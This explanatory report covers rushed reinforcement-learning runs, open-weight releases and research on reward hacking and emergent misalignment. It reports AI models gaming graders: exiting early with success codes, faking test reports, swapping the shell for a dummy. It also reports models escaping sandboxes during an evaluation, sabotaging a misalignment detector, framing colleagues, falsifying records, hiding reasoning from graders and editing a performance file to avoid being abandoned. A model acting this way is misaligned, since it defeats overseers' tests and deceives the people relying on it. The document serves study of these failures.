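# Rushed reinforcement-learning runs, open model weights and the norms for releasing large models

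## What reinforcement-learning runs and open weights are

In reinforcement learning, a computer model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training software adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, now get much of their progress in mathematics and programming this way. Some of them then publish the model for anyone to download. If a mistake was made in training, a developer can retrain or switch off the model on its own servers, but not the copies other people have downloaded.

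### Weights, base models and post-training

A language model takes in text and produces more text, one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one). To work out how likely each possible next token is, the software combines the input with the model's weights, also known as parameters, which are a very long list of numbers. Training sets these numbers, and afterwards they are stored as a large file that can be copied like any other. The download page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, a leading Chinese model, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each.

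Developers first train a model to predict text. They run an enormous quantity of text through the model, which guesses each next token, and every wrong guess shifts the weights a little. The result is called a base model. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe a base model that their employer, the Chinese company DeepSeek, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. A base model continues documents. Given a question, it may write an answer, or it may write more questions, because exam papers list one question after another. It has learned a great deal about the world and about how people solve problems, but it does not reliably use this knowledge when asked.

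Post-training covers everything the developer does to the model after pretraining. Usually the model first learns to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then goes through reinforcement learning. In the older form of this second step, the score came from another model trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Post-training also includes safety training. For DeepSeek-R1, the model described in Guo and colleagues' paper, DeepSeek assembled 106,000 prompts with responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe", trained a scoring model on them, and used its scores as part of the reward.

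Safety training changes the same weights as all other training and adds no separate safety component to the file. Anyone who has the weights can therefore reverse those changes with further training.

### Learning from answers that a program can check

In a reinforcement-learning run, a model attempts many thousands of tasks, and training software changes its weights according to how the attempts are graded. One task might be to write a short function that takes a list of dates and returns the latest one. The task, together with the tools and any simulated computer the model may use, is called an environment. A grader, here a small program, runs each finished function on ten lists for which the right answer is known. If five of sixteen attempts pass, the software changes the weights so that the model is slightly more likely to do what it did in those five and slightly less likely to do what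 it did in the other eleven. No one shows the model how to write the function, and no one needs to read its attempts.

Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts at each question, which makes more than five million attempts. They started from the base model, with no example answers for it to imitate. On the 2024 problems of the AIME, an American school mathematics contest, the share of correct answers rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model's written reasoning also grew much longer, and it began to check and revisit its own steps, which nobody had set out to teach it. Guo and colleagues note that the base model had already seen a lot of mathematical text and computer code with worked reasoning, so it could produce plausible solutions some of the time, and reinforcement learning could pick those out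 and make them common.

The grader checks ten lists, so a function that just stores the ten expected answers would pass as well as a correct one. If the model ever produced such a function, training would make it more likely to do so again. Earning a high score without doing what the task intended is called reward hacking.

DeepSeek designed R1's training to limit reward hacking. For mathematics and code, Guo and colleagues used fixed rules and test cases instead of learned scoring models, which they had found susceptible to reward hacking in large runs. Writing and general conversation have no test cases, so they used learned scores there, but only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage, because they had found that more steps could lead to hacking. Fixed rules are harder to fool than a model's judgement, but as the dates example shows, they can miss errors in cases they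 don't cover.

### From internal use to a public download

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) describes a gradient of options for releasing a model, from fully closed to fully open. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, sorts them in its database into categories that illustrate the main steps on this gradient.

| Access | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still do | Example in Epoch AI's data |
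|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased | Nothing | Anything | Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician (May 2026) |
| Service over the internet | Send requests and read replies | Watch use, block accounts, change or withdraw the model | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 |
| Open weights, restricted use | Download, run and alter, within the terms of a licence | Enforce the licence in court | Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 31B |
| Open weights, unrestricted | Download, run and alter | Publish a newer version and hope people switch | Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 |

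Outsiders can use a closed model only through the developer's own service, whereas anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. This distinction is important, and a licence does little to change it, because a licence can forbid a use but cannot technically prevent it.

People often call open-weight models "open source". Hall (2026), in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, calls the term an imprecise shorthand, since the developers usually keep their training data and code to themselves. Open-source software comes with the human-readable code anyone needs to rebuild it, whereas a person who downloads a file of weights can run and retrain the model but can't find out how it was made. The licences often differ too. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the licence for Kimi K3,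 the model from which Moonshot AI made K3.1 Pro, allows use, modification and distribution but requires certain businesses that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot AI.

Anyone can download open weights, but running a large model takes expensive hardware. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that the processors needed to run DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 model much smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro, cost at least $256,000, not including servers. People without that hardware can rent it or buy access from a company that hosts the model. They can also use a personal computer to run small models trained on a large model's output.

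Giving away the weights of an expensive model can make commercial sense. Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Krywko (2026) points out in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that published weights would let the model spread by running on other companies' computers.

### How DeepSeek-R1 joined two worries

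Reward hacking troubled researchers long before chatbots, when programs that learned to play games kept finding ways to score points without playing as their designers intended. The dispute over publishing powerful language models dates back to at least 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 for some months. These discussions were mostly separate because reward hacking was a problem for whoever ran the training, while the dispute over publication was about what malicious people might do with a model that worked as intended.

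In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model whose reasoning ability came from large-scale reinforcement learning. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called it the first serious challenge to o1, OpenAI's closed reasoning model. DeepSeek also released R1-Zero and six smaller models. It made the smaller models by training versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, which are also open-weight, on R1's output.

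*On DeepSeek's r1* (Mowshowitz, 2025) argues that if going from DeepSeek's base model to R1 cost only two or three million dollars in computing, then publishing any strong base model comes close to publishing its reasoning version too, since many organisations could pay for the missing step and nobody can undo the release of weights. The dollar figure was a guess by Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, which Mowshowitz accepted, but the argument holds even if the guess is far off, as long as the sum is small next to the cost of the base model and within many budgets. If the argument is right, a developer who trains carefully and then publishes the weights has still lost control over training, because somebody else will do the next run and decide which grader to use and how much care to take.

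Mowshowitz went further, saying that no known method of making a model safe still works once its weights are published. Guo and colleagues write more mildly that a public model is "vulnerable to further fine-tuning that could compromise inherent safety protections", and that R1's own safety was moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o of May 2024. R1 was safer with DeepSeek's risk control system, but someone who runs a downloaded copy can leave that system out. In early 2025, both sides could agree that fine-tuning can weaken a public model's protections without agreeing that the release was dangerous. Mowshowitz granted that R1 was not yet capable enough to cause the worst outcomes, and based the argument on what later models would be able to do.

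R1's developers saw reward hacking, limited the stage in which it occurred, and published both facts, so R1 should not be read as an accident. It matters here because with R1, large-scale reinforcement learning and irrevocable release became parts of one process.

### The leading open-weight models in late 2026

Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models. Moonshot AI leads with Kimi K3.1 Pro. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the company put the weights on the download site Hugging Face in early November. Z.ai publishes the GLM series, whose latest model, GLM-5.3, scores highest among open-weight models on Epoch AI's measure of hacking ability. DeepSeek still publishes its models, and Alibaba publishes some of its Qwen models and offers others only as a service.

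Amazon is the leader in the United States, having released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December. OpenAI and Google have also published weights, though for models smaller than their best. Meta was once the main American publisher of large open-weight models, but Epoch AI's data lists its April 2026 model, Muse Spark, as available only through a service.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model reached its score on an index that combines many tests. By this measure, on 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo was 177. R1 was 130 days behind when it came out, so the lag has not shrunk steadily, and it depends a good deal on which release is measured. The measure also leaves out models that laboratories have built but not released, and including them would lengthen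 the lag.

Other methods give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports an average of four months for the first part of 2026, and six to seven months for hacking ability. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyzes 17 benchmarks, found four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on tests with secret questions. "Three to seven months, perhaps more" is a fair summary for most purposes.

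People still use open-weight models despite a lag of that size. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, were Chinese and open-weight, according to a Mozilla report that Hall cites.

### When a run counts as rushed

A rushed run is one where the developer skipped or cut short checks on environments, monitoring, safety training or evaluation to save time. In the dates example, that could mean nobody tried to cheat the grader before training began, or nobody read a sample of the passing attempts during training. The safety tests might also have covered an early version of the model rather than the one the company released.

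A run's speed and size do not determine whether it was rushed. A developer with more computers, or with environments it checked months earlier, can finish quickly without skipping anything, while a slow run can still be careless. Bad behaviour in a finished model does not prove haste either, because a careful run can also produce a model that cheats.

Outsiders can seldom tell whether a reinforcement-learning run was rushed. Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, about fourteen weeks later, in late October. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more computing spent on post-training, including reinforcement learning across "hundreds of downstream domains". That much training in so short a time might suggest a rushed run, but the post also lists "a shared platform for environment quality checks" among the systems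 that the company improved for the run. This is evidence that checks took place, but not of how many environments failed them or what the company did about those that failed.

Developers who release a model's weights seldom publish the information needed to judge whether its reinforcement-learning run was rushed: how they tested the graders, what their monitoring caught, and which evaluations they ran on the final weights and for how long. This gap goes back to R1. DeepSeek's R1 paper was unusually open about its algorithm, rewards and failed experiments. But Mowshowitz quotes a commentator who praised the paper and added that it contained approximately nothing about the details of its reinforcement-learning environments.

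## How a reinforcement-learning run works and what haste leaves out

In a reinforcement-learning run, the developer chooses environments, writes graders, runs and monitors the training loop, adds safety training and tests the finished model. Every step has a check that takes time, and the training software runs just as smoothly without the check.

### Choosing environments and writing graders

Someone has to check that a model can complete each task in the intended way with the tools it has, which is slow when there are thousands of tasks. If a task is broken or impossible, only attempts that cheat can pass, so training on it can only teach the model to cheat. OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it is also expanding its use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

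Trying to cheat the graders before the run won't uncover every weakness. OpenAI told an agent to recreate a software package and found that it had obtained the original and submitted a copy, which earned a high reward. A grader that only tests whether the package works will pass a copy, so someone has to check how the agent produced the package.

### Turning scores into an update

Once the tasks are ready, the software can run the training loop without anyone's help. A widely used version is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and later used for R1. The model makes a group of attempts at each question (64 in DeepSeekMath), and the software compares each attempt's score with the rest of the group to calculate its "advantage". Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.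 The further the advantage is from zero, the more strongly the attempt changes the weights.

The older method, PPO, needs a second model of about the same size to estimate what score to expect. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves a lot of memory and computing. The formula for the advantage of attempt i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where r_i is the attempt's score, and mean(r) and std(r) are the average and the standard deviation of the scores in its group.

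Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a programming task. Seven fail and score 0. One finds the expected answers in a file, prints them and scores 1. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the cheating attempt gets an advantage of about 2.65, and each failure gets about −0.38. If four of the eight attempts instead pass honestly, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each passing attempt gets 1 and each failing attempt gets −1. If all eight fail or all eight pass, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. *RePO* (2025) lists this as a weakness of GRPO on tasks that are much too easy or much too hard.

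| Passing attempts | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure | Pass, without dividing by std | Failure, without dividing by std |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 64 | 7.94 | −0.13 | 0.98 | −0.02 |
| 1 of 8 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.88 | −0.13 |
| 2 of 8 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 4 of 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| None, or all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A rare cheat on a nearly impossible task therefore gets a much stronger push than an ordinary honest solution on a task of medium difficulty. GRPO also divides each attempt's push across its tokens, so a short passing attempt moves the model more per token than a long one, and a cheat that skips the work can easily be short. But the software limits how far a single update can move the model, so an advantage of 2.65 doesn't produce exactly 2.65 times the change.

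An honest solution that was the only pass in its group would also get 2.65. Hard tasks are attractive to developers because GRPO strongly reinforces a rare success. But the formula uses only the score, and on the hardest tasks cheats are likely to make up a larger share of the passing attempts.

### Training without the division

Much of the 2.65 comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which is small when nearly all attempts fail. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) treats the division as a flaw because it gives extra weight to very hard and very easy questions, and proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves it out. The lone cheat then gets 0.88 and each of the four honest passes gets 0.5, so the ratio between them falls from 2.65 to 1.75. In groups of 64, the ratio between a lone pass and a pass on a half-solved task falls from almost eight to about two. Removing the division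 also shrinks the push from a lone pass, by nearly threefold in groups of 8 and up to tenfold in groups of 64 to 128, according to *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

The variant therefore weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. Its inventors tested it on mathematics questions with a small model and measured accuracy and answer length. The claim that it would reduce reward hacking is an inference from the formula.

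There are reasons to keep the division. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) explains that it preserves a usable signal when successes are rare, and Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents it as a trade-off. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) argues that GRPO gives correct answers to hard questions too little credit. If a model passes a task once in 100 attempts, the advantage of a pass should be about 9.9, but with a group of eight attempts it can be at most 2.65. If a developer corrected for this, the model would learn faster from both rare successes and rare cheats.

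A developer can also save memory and computing by dropping the part of the update that penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeekMath included this penalty. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* leaves it out on the grounds that a rule-based grader stays accurate however far the model drifts. That argument is reasonable when the rule compares a final answer with the right one, but weaker for programming environments, where a model that has drifted far enough may pass the tests in a way nobody foresaw.

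### Would less reinforcement learning help?

Some people conclude that developers should do less reinforcement learning. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, an essay from soon after OpenAI announced its o1 and o3 reasoning models, argues that training a model to imitate human text puts little pressure on it to exceed human ability or to deceive strategically. Rewarding results, it argues, favours planning and any reasoning that leads to the result, whether or not people can follow it. One commenter agreed that adding reinforcement learning to a given model makes it riskier. Much of their disagreement was over whether to compare models of equal ability. The commenter did, and preferred a weaker text predictor that works through a problem in readable steps to a stronger one that does the same work out of sight. The essay's author replied that ability shouldn't be held equal, because it is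 the thing to limit.

A more recent version of the argument is about which tasks to use. On this view, the most useful training tasks are at the edge of a model's ability, where it usually fails but will pass if it gets 64 tries. Because the model can barely pass these tasks, any habit that doesn't help it pass, such as checking whether its solution is what the user wanted, lowers its score. Training gradually removes such habits and leaves a drive to satisfy the grader. The proposed remedy is to train on tasks that the model passes about one time in four, and to accept a slightly less capable model.

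Cheating is a greater worry on hard tasks because it makes up a larger share of the attempts that pass. If a model cheats successfully on 1% of its attempts at any task, cheats will make up about 4% of passing attempts on tasks it solves honestly one time in four, 39% on tasks it solves honestly one time in 64, and 91% on tasks it solves honestly one time in a thousand. Real models may well cheat more often when they are stuck, which would make the difference larger.

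GRPO's signal is strongest on tasks the model passes half the time, which weakens the premise that the most useful tasks are those it usually fails. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that in large groups, the strength of the signal from a task with pass rate p is proportional to √(p(1 − p)). At a pass rate of one in four, the signal is still 87% of the maximum, but at one in 64 it is only 25%. Small groups make very hard tasks even less productive. With eight attempts at a task the model passes one time in 64, 88% of groups contain no pass and so give no signal. But the formula doesn't measure whether a solution teaches the model something new. Developers presumably still use hard tasks because the first solution to a hard problem can do that, whereas the twentieth solution to a familiar problem mostly makes the model more reliable.

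Developers can also keep the hard tasks and use smaller groups. For *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), researchers trained a model with one billion parameters on school mathematics questions, including some that the base model had answered correctly in at most 8 of 64 attempts. Training with 5 attempts per question usually ended at similar accuracy to training with 64, and used less computing early on. The only passing attempt in a group of 5 gets an advantage of 2, compared with 7.94 in a group of 64. The results suggest that developers could give up some of the extra weight on rare passes without losing much accuracy, though the experiment didn't examine cheating, and a large model on long programming tasks may behave differently.

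There is some direct evidence that models misbehave on tasks they can't do. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models broke out of the isolated computers they were supposed to stay in and exchanged messages about how to get the answers. OpenAI reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Because this happened in an evaluation, it doesn't show how the models learned to cheat, though it does show where they cheat.

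Dropping nearly impossible tasks looks like the most useful part of the proposal. Training less overall is harder to judge. If the model learns less from easier tasks, a developer who wants the same ability will run more of them, and some of the cheating will come back. A proper test would train two copies of a model to the same level of ability, one on tasks it passes a quarter of the time and one on tasks it almost never passes, and compare how often they cheat.

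### Monitoring the run

While the model trains, the developer can watch its average score, which takes no extra work, or examine what the model is doing, which takes people or other models and a good deal of computing. The average score isn't enough, because it can look healthy when a run has failed. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book about failed training runs, describes a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* reports two runs that started from the same early version of a model and differed only in the random seed. Their reward curves were nearly identical. On new questions, one model improved, while the other barely improved on its first try and did worse than before when it had 32 tries. The problem disappeared when training started from a version with more pretraining, so it may not affect large models.

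OpenAI learned the same lesson on a much larger scale when, after the July incident, it reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model mainly responsible. Attempts at complex cheating, such as searching for hidden files or evaluation code, had become more common during the run, and training had then reinforced them. OpenAI had been monitoring many of its large runs. It now requires monitoring of the model's reasoning in all training and evaluation that uses tools, for models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models while it improved security.

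Monitoring also requires someone with the time and authority to act. An OpenAI team had noticed some of the agents' unauthorised activity in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant it was. Under the new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

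### Reasoning graded by mistake

This kind of monitoring relies on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI describes the chain of thought as a private space in which training does not punish the model for what it thinks. If a grader can see the reasoning and lowers the score when it mentions a cheat, the model may learn to cheat without mentioning it. So another check on every environment is that the grader never sees the reasoning.

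In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally trained some released models with graders that could see the models' chain of thought. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts in GPT-5.4 Thinking's training. OpenAI discovered the mistake when it scanned past runs with a system it had built to detect such cases automatically. Redwood Research read a draft of the disclosure and published its assessment as *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

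OpenAI concluded that the mistake probably did little harm. Access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the scores the graders gave. A measure of how much an observer can learn from a model's reasoning also stayed about the same during the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training of a second model, GPT-5.4 Instant, without the mistake and got a similar result, but it didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

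Redwood Research mostly agreed, and said the evidence removed about 80% of its concern. The remaining concern was about rare events. Suppose the model mentioned a dangerous goal in one affected attempt out of a thousand, and the grader marked down only that attempt. Training could teach the model to stop mentioning the goal without changing either of OpenAI's measurements. Redwood put the chance that training had hidden something of this kind at perhaps 3%, but large runs contain so many attempts that even a tiny fraction can amount to a lot of training. OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately graded reasoning, nearly all of them with more affected samples than any of the released models had. But those experiments measured other properties of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounded, which may change at a different speed.

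Anthropic made the same mistake on a larger share of its training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed the reasoning in about 8% of the training episodes of Claude Mythos Preview and also affected two earlier models. Anthropic had already reported a separate, much smaller error of this kind in one of those earlier models.

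Redwood estimated that someone could have noticed the larger error in a few hours by reading 100 random examples of what the graders received. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance that 100 random ones include no faulty episode is about 1 in 4,000. At OpenAI's 1.5%, the same check would miss the fault about 22% of the time, so catching it reliably would take a larger sample or an automatic test. One such test is to change the reasoning, leave the rest of the attempt alone and see whether the score changes. Redwood thought one person could build a fairly reliable checking process in a couple of weeks. Redwood's estimates are an outsider's guesses, and so is its explanation that many teams were building environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them. If that is right, the cause was poor organisation as much as haste.

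### Whether safety training survives

A developer can do safety training before, during or after the training that makes the model more capable. If it comes first, later training might undo it. *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, an essay about the July incident, argues that good values can survive if they are strong enough at the start. Reinforcement strengthens whatever produced a successful attempt, so if a motive to help led the model to solve a task, training should strengthen that motive along with the skill. A commenter replied that what a model brings into reinforcement learning doesn't reliably survive it today, and will survive less often as runs get bigger. After a prediction that Anthropic's models were better in this respect failed, the essay's author told readers to discount the argument.

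The most relevant measurements come from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a run meant to increase its abilities. They made two copies of each version and trained each copy on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a programming task.

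Early in the run, the model broke its promise 40% of the time if the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% of the time if they said it rewarded honesty. Late in the run, the figures were 87% and 9%. The late version had also broken its promise nearly 87% of the time before it was given any documents. On 14 programming evaluations where the choice was only about coding style, the model's tendency to side with the grader also rose on average, though the amount varied by evaluation.

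These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the results can't show it wearing off, but they suggest that later safety training may be less effective. The late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it had learned that the grader favored honesty. A developer who rewarded honesty could easily mistake this for success, when the model may only have learned what graders favor in situations like those in training. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work by some of the same researchers, in which safety training carried over to new situations less well when the model was more aware of being graded.

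To find out whether safety training is wearing off, a developer has to run the same safety tests right after that training and again after each further stretch of capability training. A developer in a hurry may be tempted to run them once and assume the result still holds.

### Testing the finished model

Testing an earlier version instead of the final weights saves time because training can continue during the tests, but it can miss later changes. In the o3 results, the gap between the two copies was 16 percentage points early in the run and 78 points late in the run.

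Using fewer test questions saves time too. Verma describes a ranking based on 36 examples that changed when the test grew to 500. Detecting rare behaviour takes many more examples. If a model does something dangerous in one attempt out of a thousand, a test of 500 attempts will miss it about 61% of the time, and it takes about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The length of each attempt also matters. OpenAI found that agents using an unusually large amount of reasoning were the main cause of the July incident, and that some agents turned to riskier strategies as they put in more effort. A test that stops each attempt early could miss this behaviour.

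More testing time won't solve every problem, because a model that has learned to please graders may also do well on safety tests, which have graders of their own. Højmark and colleagues designed their method partly to avoid this problem. The method is slow because, for each comparison, they had to write two sets of documents and train two copies of the model, each on about 20 million tokens, before they could begin testing.

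## Whether cheating in training makes a model misaligned elsewhere

A model that has learned to cheat on programming tests is an unreliable programmer. If rewarding those cheats also makes it lie or commit sabotage in unrelated work, one carelessly designed grader can make the whole model untrustworthy, and a developer may publish the weights without noticing. Since 2025, several groups have deliberately trained models to cheat and looked for this effect. Anthropic found a strong one, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) found an inconsistent one, and a later experiment showed almost none.

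### From a trick to a disposition

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, without using reinforcement learning. They trained chat models to imitate an assistant that wrote insecure code and didn't mention it. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. In a control experiment, the training examples contained the same code, but the user had requested insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. Those models behaved normally on the standard tests. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts Betley's explanation that writing insecure code on request doesn't imply that the assistant has bad intentions.

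OpenAI examined the internal activity of a model that had become misaligned in this way and found a pattern that grew stronger when the model misbehaved. Turning the pattern up or down made the model more or less misaligned. OpenAI concluded that the narrow training strengthens a "misaligned persona" in the model. It also found that further training on correct information moved the model back towards good behaviour.

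Reinforcement learning might do the same thing. When a model cheats and passes, training strengthens whatever led it to cheat. If that was knowledge of a single exploit, the model will cheat only where the exploit works. If it was a habit of looking for whatever raises the score, the model will also cheat on new tasks where it can guess how the grader works. If training changed something like the model's character, the change would show up even where there is no score to gain. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes this last change as a step from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model". The experiments are easiest to understand as attempts to tell these possibilities apart.

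### Anthropic's experiment

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught a pretrained model about some ways to cheat, then ran reinforcement learning in real programming environments from Claude's development where those cheats worked. In one version of the experiment, the model learned about the cheats from hints in the prompt, and in the other from invented documents added to its earlier training. One cheat ends the program with a success code before any test runs. Another returns an object that counts as equal to anything a test compares it with. A third alters the test report so that every test appears to have passed.

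The researchers then gave the model six tests of misalignment. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes its own versions of two that matter for the later studies. In Frame Colleague, the model works as a trading assistant and can fabricate a legal violation by a human colleague, which would lead the firm to expand the AI's role. In Monitor Disruption, a company is about to install a system that can detect misalignment, and the model has information it could use to blackmail someone into stopping the installation.

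Misalignment rose sharply on all of Anthropic's tests when the model learned to cheat, according to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*. CyberScoop quotes the researchers' list of what they saw, which includes cooperating with hackers, framing colleagues and sabotaging safety research. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* gives two examples of behaviour that nobody had trained the model to produce. The model reasoned in private that it wanted to hack Anthropic's servers when asked about its goals, and then prepared a lie about wanting to help people. When asked to help write code for the study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment.

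The result is strong evidence that learning to cheat can change a model's behaviour far outside programming. It is weaker evidence about what a rushed run would do, because the researchers told the model how to cheat, and Anthropic reportedly found it very hard to get Claude to discover the cheats without help. Golechha and colleagues still consider the set-up plausible, since text about reward hacking could easily get into pretraining data and may already have.

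### Repeating the experiment on open models

Outsiders have neither Claude's weights nor Anthropic's environments. In March 2026, Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute published a reproduction built from public components. They used two Olmo 3 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models, with 20 and 120 billion. The tasks were competitive programming problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them, and the same three cheats worked on them.

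When the prompt described the cheats and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat under most training settings. When the only information about the cheats came from roughly 70,000 invented documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat but neither gpt-oss model did.

Misbehaviour elsewhere was inconsistent. With hints in the prompt, Olmo 32B framed its colleague 27% of the time but gave misaligned answers to only 1.2% of Betley's open-ended questions, and gpt-oss-120B barely changed. With documents, one Olmo 7B run framed its colleague 65% of the time, and another that differed only in its random seed did so 39% of the time. Golechha and colleagues also trained control models with the loopholes closed. Compared with these controls, the overall increase in misalignment was significant for Olmo 32B and less clear for Olmo 7B, whose control model had also become slightly more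 misaligned.

The average scores understate the effect. The worse of the two Olmo 7B runs that relied on documents alone has an average of 12.8%, but this is the sum of four test scores divided by six. Golechha and colleagues had dropped the other two tests as unsuitable for open models. Dividing by four gives 19%, though most of that comes from one test, Frame Colleague.

Some of their runs also penalized drift from a reference copy of the model. The models in those runs still learned to cheat, but they more often wrote reasoning that described an honest attempt at the problem. These models also showed less misalignment. Anthropic had not described this pattern. The comparison rests on very few runs, but if it holds up, a penalty that looks like a safety measure could make cheating harder to catch by reading the model's reasoning.

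Jose and Stastny got a clearer result from a single model, Llama-3.3-70B. They took 103 programming problems, changed the tests so that correct code would fail, and gave the model hints about how to get round them. In runs where the model learned to cheat, it ended up cheating almost every time, and its misalignment rose as it cheated more. Misalignment did not rise in this way in runs where the model never learned to cheat. Both kinds of run used the same model and tasks, so this is good evidence that the cheating, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the misalignment.

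### Cheating without the wider misbehaviour

An experiment from June 2026 left out both the hints and the documents, so the models had to find the cheats themselves. The researchers trained Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B on a wide range of programming environments with loopholes. Both learned to cheat, and gpt-oss-120B often wrote "let's cheat" first. On one group of tasks, the researchers had protected many of the tests and expected the model to have to reason its way around each one. Instead, the model learned to replace the computer's command shell with a dummy program that always reported success.

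The model's habit of cheating carried over to some new tasks. In one, it mostly cheated by doing the long calculations before the clock started, though the researchers had expected it to use more processors than it was allowed. In others, it tried the first exploit it came up with and then stopped, or never looked at how the task was scored.

Misalignment scores on Anthropic's six tests stayed close to zero, except for Kimi K2.5, which sometimes failed Monitor Disruption but had also done so before the training. The researchers then tried to provoke misalignment by adding prompts that called cheating unsafe and a sign of a broken model. In Anthropic's experiments, strict prohibitions had made the wider misbehaviour worse, presumably because a model that cheats anyway is also learning to disobey. In this study, the models kept cheating, never mentioned the prohibition and behaved no worse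 elsewhere.

The researchers concluded that their models had learned a collection of tricks and a mild inclination to use them. They also said that their training may have been too weak to produce more than this, that nearly all the tasks involved software, and that Kimi K2.5 had been hard to train. Both models do develop emergent misalignment when trained to imitate bad examples.

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI looked for a misaligned persona in o3, a model it was developing for release. It examined part of the training that made o3 more capable, before any safety training. It found no sign of one, and no misaligned answers on the two of Anthropic's tests that it ran. But successful reward hacking stayed very rare throughout this part of the training, so the result is weak evidence about what happens to a model that learns to cheat.

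A late version of o3 falsified records 95% of the time in a test that pushed it hard towards a goal, even though it showed no villainous persona. Over the same training, the share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 21%, and it began to search its environments for a grader. This looks more like a habit of looking for how it will be scored than a change of character, and it fits the earlier finding that o3's choices came to depend more on what it believed graders rewarded.

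### The 74.4% figure

*The Missing Half* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher number. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed risky behaviour in 74.4% of training runs when it had only background information. The researchers, who were not studying reward hacking, gave models ordinary programming problems with a story added to the prompt, then ran the resulting code. In one story, a file recorded the model's performance in training, and a poor result might lead the developers to abandon the model. The prompt didn't suggest acting on this, but the model could write code that changed the file.

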